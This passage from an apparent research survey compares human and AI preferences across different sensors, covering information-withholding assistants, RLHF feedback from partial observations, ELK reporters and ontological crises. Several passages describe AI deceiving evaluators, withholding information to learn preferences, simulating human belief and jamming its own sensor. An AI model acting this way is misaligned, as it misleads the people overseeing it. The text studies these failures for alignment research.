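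Finding the best pair of strategies is NEXP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Even an assistant that shares the person's goal may do best to hide information. Emmons and colleagues call an action *observation-interfering* if some other action would have had the same effects and immediate reward but given the person a strictly more informative reading, in Blackwell's sense. They prove that an optimal assistant sometimes has to take such actions even when the person also acts optimally, because hiding one thing may be its only way to communicate another.

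For example, suppose an assistant knows which of two restaurants is closed but can't send messages. It could blank out the closed restaurant's menu. Someone who knows the assistant does this learns more from the blank than they would from the menu. This fits with another of their results, that there is always an optimal pair of strategies that avoids interference if we judge the assistant's policy as a whole instead of action by action.

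Emmons and colleagues also find less benign reasons to interfere. If a person always picks the option with the highest immediate reward, the assistant may withhold information to learn the person's preferences from what they choose. This incentive disappears if the person can tell the assistant their preferences. An assistant may also withhold information from someone who makes more mistakes when they have more of it.

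Pooling also helps only with things that somebody senses, and neither party's sensors detect the missing person. More sensors might help. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to have several independent cameras, but say these may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan, and they consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it. Emmons and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the reward on the world itself, but this assumes an agreed list of world states, and the person who cares about ghosts would want a different list.

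### Comparing choices over shared options

Another approach is to compare what a person and an AI choose when they face the same options, without considering their states. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, relies on choices of this kind. People rate or compare a system's outputs, and the system learns to produce outputs they would rate highly.

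Preferences are hard to compare because one option can look different through different sensors. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a 2017 experiment in which an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The evaluators watched a video and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that failures can arise when people give RLHF feedback from partial observations, and argues that deception is one of them.

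*The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if its news broadcasts show mass graves, but doesn't notice a genocide that nobody reported. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to be hidden. It could instead ask people to rank its actions, but this works only if they can foresee the consequences. Some actions may also involve concepts they don't have, just as people a few centuries ago had no concept of genetic engineering.

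Lang and Forré propose working out what the evaluators *believed* they were rating. They describe a course of events by its *features*, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, and assume that

rating = Σ (believed strength of the feature) × (value of the feature).

If the evaluators believed that the hand had grasped the ball, their approval supports grasping the ball but not hovering in front of it.

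This can still leave some values undetermined. Suppose the two features are that the diamond is safe and that the camera works, and that every scene leads the evaluators to believe either both or neither. They rate a scene 10 if they believe both and 0 if they believe neither. The values of the two features must then add up to 10, but any split is consistent with the ratings, so a safe diamond behind a broken camera could be worth anything. A rating of one more scene would determine both values if that scene convinced the evaluators that the diamond was safe and the camera broken. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the linear span of the evaluators' beliefs includes every feature combination that can occur.

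But this requires knowing the evaluators' features and beliefs, and nobody has a complete list of either. Lang and Forré make a preliminary proposal to use a richer set of features from a large trained network, provided that a linear map can turn them into the evaluators' features. This would make better use of the available choices, but some values don't affect choices at all. Wentworth points out that an observer can't infer from even a perfect reasoner's behaviour how much it values the happiness of people it can never affect.

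### Translating through shared variables

If both agents model the same world, it may be possible to translate a utility from one model into the other. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that replaces its own model. Suppose the agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it no longer has a way to evaluate its goal. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

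De Blanc's remedy is an approximate version of bisimulation. A program looks for two maps, one from the old states to the new and one back, that let each model predict the other's transitions and sensor readings as accurately as possible. The maps can be probabilistic, so a new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another.

In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of the program matches each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and splits the new center cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells. The right end gets utility 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect.

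The example is an easy case because the agent can see the cell it wants. If it had wanted the third of the four cells, the same map would give the five new cells utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. In the old corridor, the third cell was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the new corridor, the fourth cell is one step from the right end and the third is two steps from the left end, and the old utility doesn't determine which of them the agent wanted.

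The method also can't prevent a diamond from being replaced with a perfect fake. If the old model has only one state in which the camera shows a diamond, matching the sensor readings moves both the real diamond and the fake towards that state, and so towards the same utility. De Blanc also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same and leaves replaced sensors as an open problem, so the method doesn't yet apply to a person and an AI that sense different things.

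An agent can avoid ontological crises by defining its utility on its sensor readings, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about the world, and an agent might manipulate its readings instead of changing the world, as the AI did by setting Y.

Natural latents offer a way to translate without matching whole models, provided the agents make the same predictions about some shared observables. In the X/Y example, a single reading of Y is far from an exact match for X, but an AI that could take several independent readings would come close to sharing the person's variable, just as more flips identified the coin from the bag. Natural latents don't always exist, as Wentworth and Lorell note, and tampering with Y would break the link between the readings and X.

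Even if a good translation exists, training may not find it. Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a *reporter* to the SmartVault's predictor, to answer questions using the information in the predictor. One possible reporter is a *direct translator*. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, this reporter finds the diamond's position and reports "inside the vault" or "in a robber's bag". Another is a *human simulator*, which answers with what a person would believe after watching the footage. If the training questions are easy enough for people to answer correctly, the two reporters give the same answers, so they score equally well.

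The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, offered prizes for solutions. *Prizes for ELK proposals* assumes that both models reflect one underlying reality and that a translation exists, but leaves open how to carry it out. One proposal in the center's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters that respond to what is actually happening. If two worlds produce identical footage but the diamond is missing from one, a human simulator gives the same answers in both. But a reporter that got every answer backwards would also respond to the difference, so sensitivity alone doesn't make a reporter honest.

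Friedl and colleagues show that it is hard to train an AI to be honest through feedback. Suppose an AI sees both X and Y, but the evaluator who marks its answers to "Is X equal to 1?" sees only Y. An AI that reports X is marked correct 90% of the time, and one that reports Y is always marked correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally under all conditions will say what the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make them elsewhere, training may still produce such an AI, unless the method has some way to favour an honest one.

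This means that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest reporter. It doesn't show that dishonest reporters are likely, or that methods that examine the network's internals must fail. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the person and the AI use the same variables, so their result concerns honesty more than translation. They ask what an honest answer would be if the question were about a variable that matches nothing in the AI's model.

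*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) argues that the gap between the two reporters is no longer purely theoretical. It cites evidence that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can read information about truth from a network's activations. These findings suggest that models often have knowledge they don't express. They don't show which kind of reporter would result from training, or whether a network's variables match a person's when the network and the person have different sensors.

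### Accepting that some preferences are not comparable

An AI that has no variable for ghosts may have no preference that corresponds to a person's preference about ghosts. It seems more accurate to admit this than to force a match. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, builds a general theory around this attitude. Takahashi argues that people who watch the same events often disagree because they have formed different states from what they saw, before any conflict of values arises. A state is adequate only for a particular target, which it must predict about as well as the full record would.

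Takahashi concludes that AI alignment should aim for "processability, not agreement". One agent should be able to use another's states within its own model, even if the two never share them. In this proposal, AI systems should mediate between people, show what each translation leaves out, and leave the final choice to people.

Takahashi is right that states depend on the target, as the example of the coin and its delayed copy showed. Takahashi also argues that diverse observers detect errors that no single one would notice. This is plausible, since the X-observer can see changes that the Y-observer can't.

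However, the theory has serious gaps as a way to compare preferences. Takahashi measures *transformation loss* as the information about the target in the sender's state minus the information about it that remains after translation. In the X/Y example, the person's state contains 1 bit about X and the AI's reading contains 0.531, so the loss is 0.469 bits. But this measure doesn't depend on how the values are labeled. A translation that swapped 0 and 1 would have no loss, yet an AI that acted on the result without swapping them back would work against the person every time.

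Processability has a similar weakness. Takahashi proposes to test translations by whether they improve people's understanding and reduce their resistance, but a convincing report based on a jammed sensor might well reduce resistance. The theory's five hypotheses are also untested, and Takahashi says that it doesn't provide a complete model or an estimation algorithm. The suggestion that AI systems should show what a translation leaves out is useful, but a system can do this only if it still has the missing information, and the AI that jammed its sensor may not have it.

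People can also call preferences incomparable too soon. The person and the AI that shared a goal disagreed about the button only because the AI had misread X, and a few more readings would usually have corrected the error. Requiring an exactly shared variable would also be too strict, because the noise in Y rules one out even though the AI's reading is still a good guide to what the person wants. It makes more sense to reserve "incomparable" for cases like the ghosts, where nothing in the other model corresponds even approximately. Even then, somebody has to decide what the AI should do, and ignoring a preference because the AI can't translate it in effect gives that preference a weight of zero.

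### Can any behaviour count as maximizing utility?

If states depend on the sensor, the claim that an agent maximizes utility over states may be empty. It is informative only if some possible behaviour would count against it, and a modeller who can choose the states freely may be able to explain any behaviour.

Suppose a lamp is either red or green. At each time step, an agent can press a button, which changes the colour, or wait, which leaves it alone. The agent always presses the button.

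A modeller who is *free to choose the sensor* can make this behaviour optimal. Suppose the lamp is red at tick 0, and the modeller adds a clock, so that a state consists of the colour and whether the tick is even or odd. The utility is 1 for red on even ticks and green on odd ticks, and 0 otherwise. The agent then gets 1 at every tick by always pressing, and would get less if it ever waited. The modeller can do the same for any behaviour by choosing a sensor that reports the entire past and assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the agent in fact did.

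This explanation isn't available with the agent's actual interface. Suppose the agent sees only the colour. Future colours depend only on the present colour and on future presses, so there are two predictive states, red and green. An agent that wants the largest total utility over a long run should get to whichever colour has the higher utility and then wait. Constant pressing is optimal only if the two utilities are equal, in which case every behaviour is optimal. Counting ticks internally wouldn't add any predictive states, because histories with even and odd numbers of ticks give the same predictions if they end in the same colour.

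Fixing the interface therefore gives the claim some content. It also makes the clock explanation testable for an agent that has a clock. If someone moves the clock forward by one tick, an agent with the clock utility should wait once and then go back to pressing, while an agent that just presses will keep pressing.

The argument depends on the interface, but it also assumes that the agent values states one at a time. Someone who likes to see a lamp blink has an understandable preference about pairs of successive colours, and constant pressing satisfies it.

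The argument also assumes that the utility is constant on the agent's predictive states, and Wentworth's examples show that many human values don't meet this condition. A person might keep pressing because each press sends a dollar to a charity that never writes back, and the lamp's colour doesn't reflect that motive. We can again explain any behaviour if we allow utilities over things the agent never observes, but forbidding them excludes much of what people care about.

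A reasonable compromise is to allow such a motive only if the modeller says what the hidden thing is and tests for it separately. For instance, someone could tell the person that the charity has closed and see whether they stop pressing. This test adds a new observation to the interface, so the original interface wasn't enough to settle the question.

A fixed interface also doesn't determine what the agent thinks its readings mean. The AI in the earlier example wants X to be 1 and presses the button when Y is 0. An AI that wants X to be 0, but mistakenly thinks Y is usually the opposite of X, would press at the same times. The interface can't distinguish these explanations because it describes how Y responds to the AI's actions and contains no information about X. We could distinguish them by showing the AI past values of X alongside its readings. If it wants X to be 1, it will keep pressing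 when Y is 0, but if it wants X to be 0, it will discover its mistake and start pressing when Y is 1.
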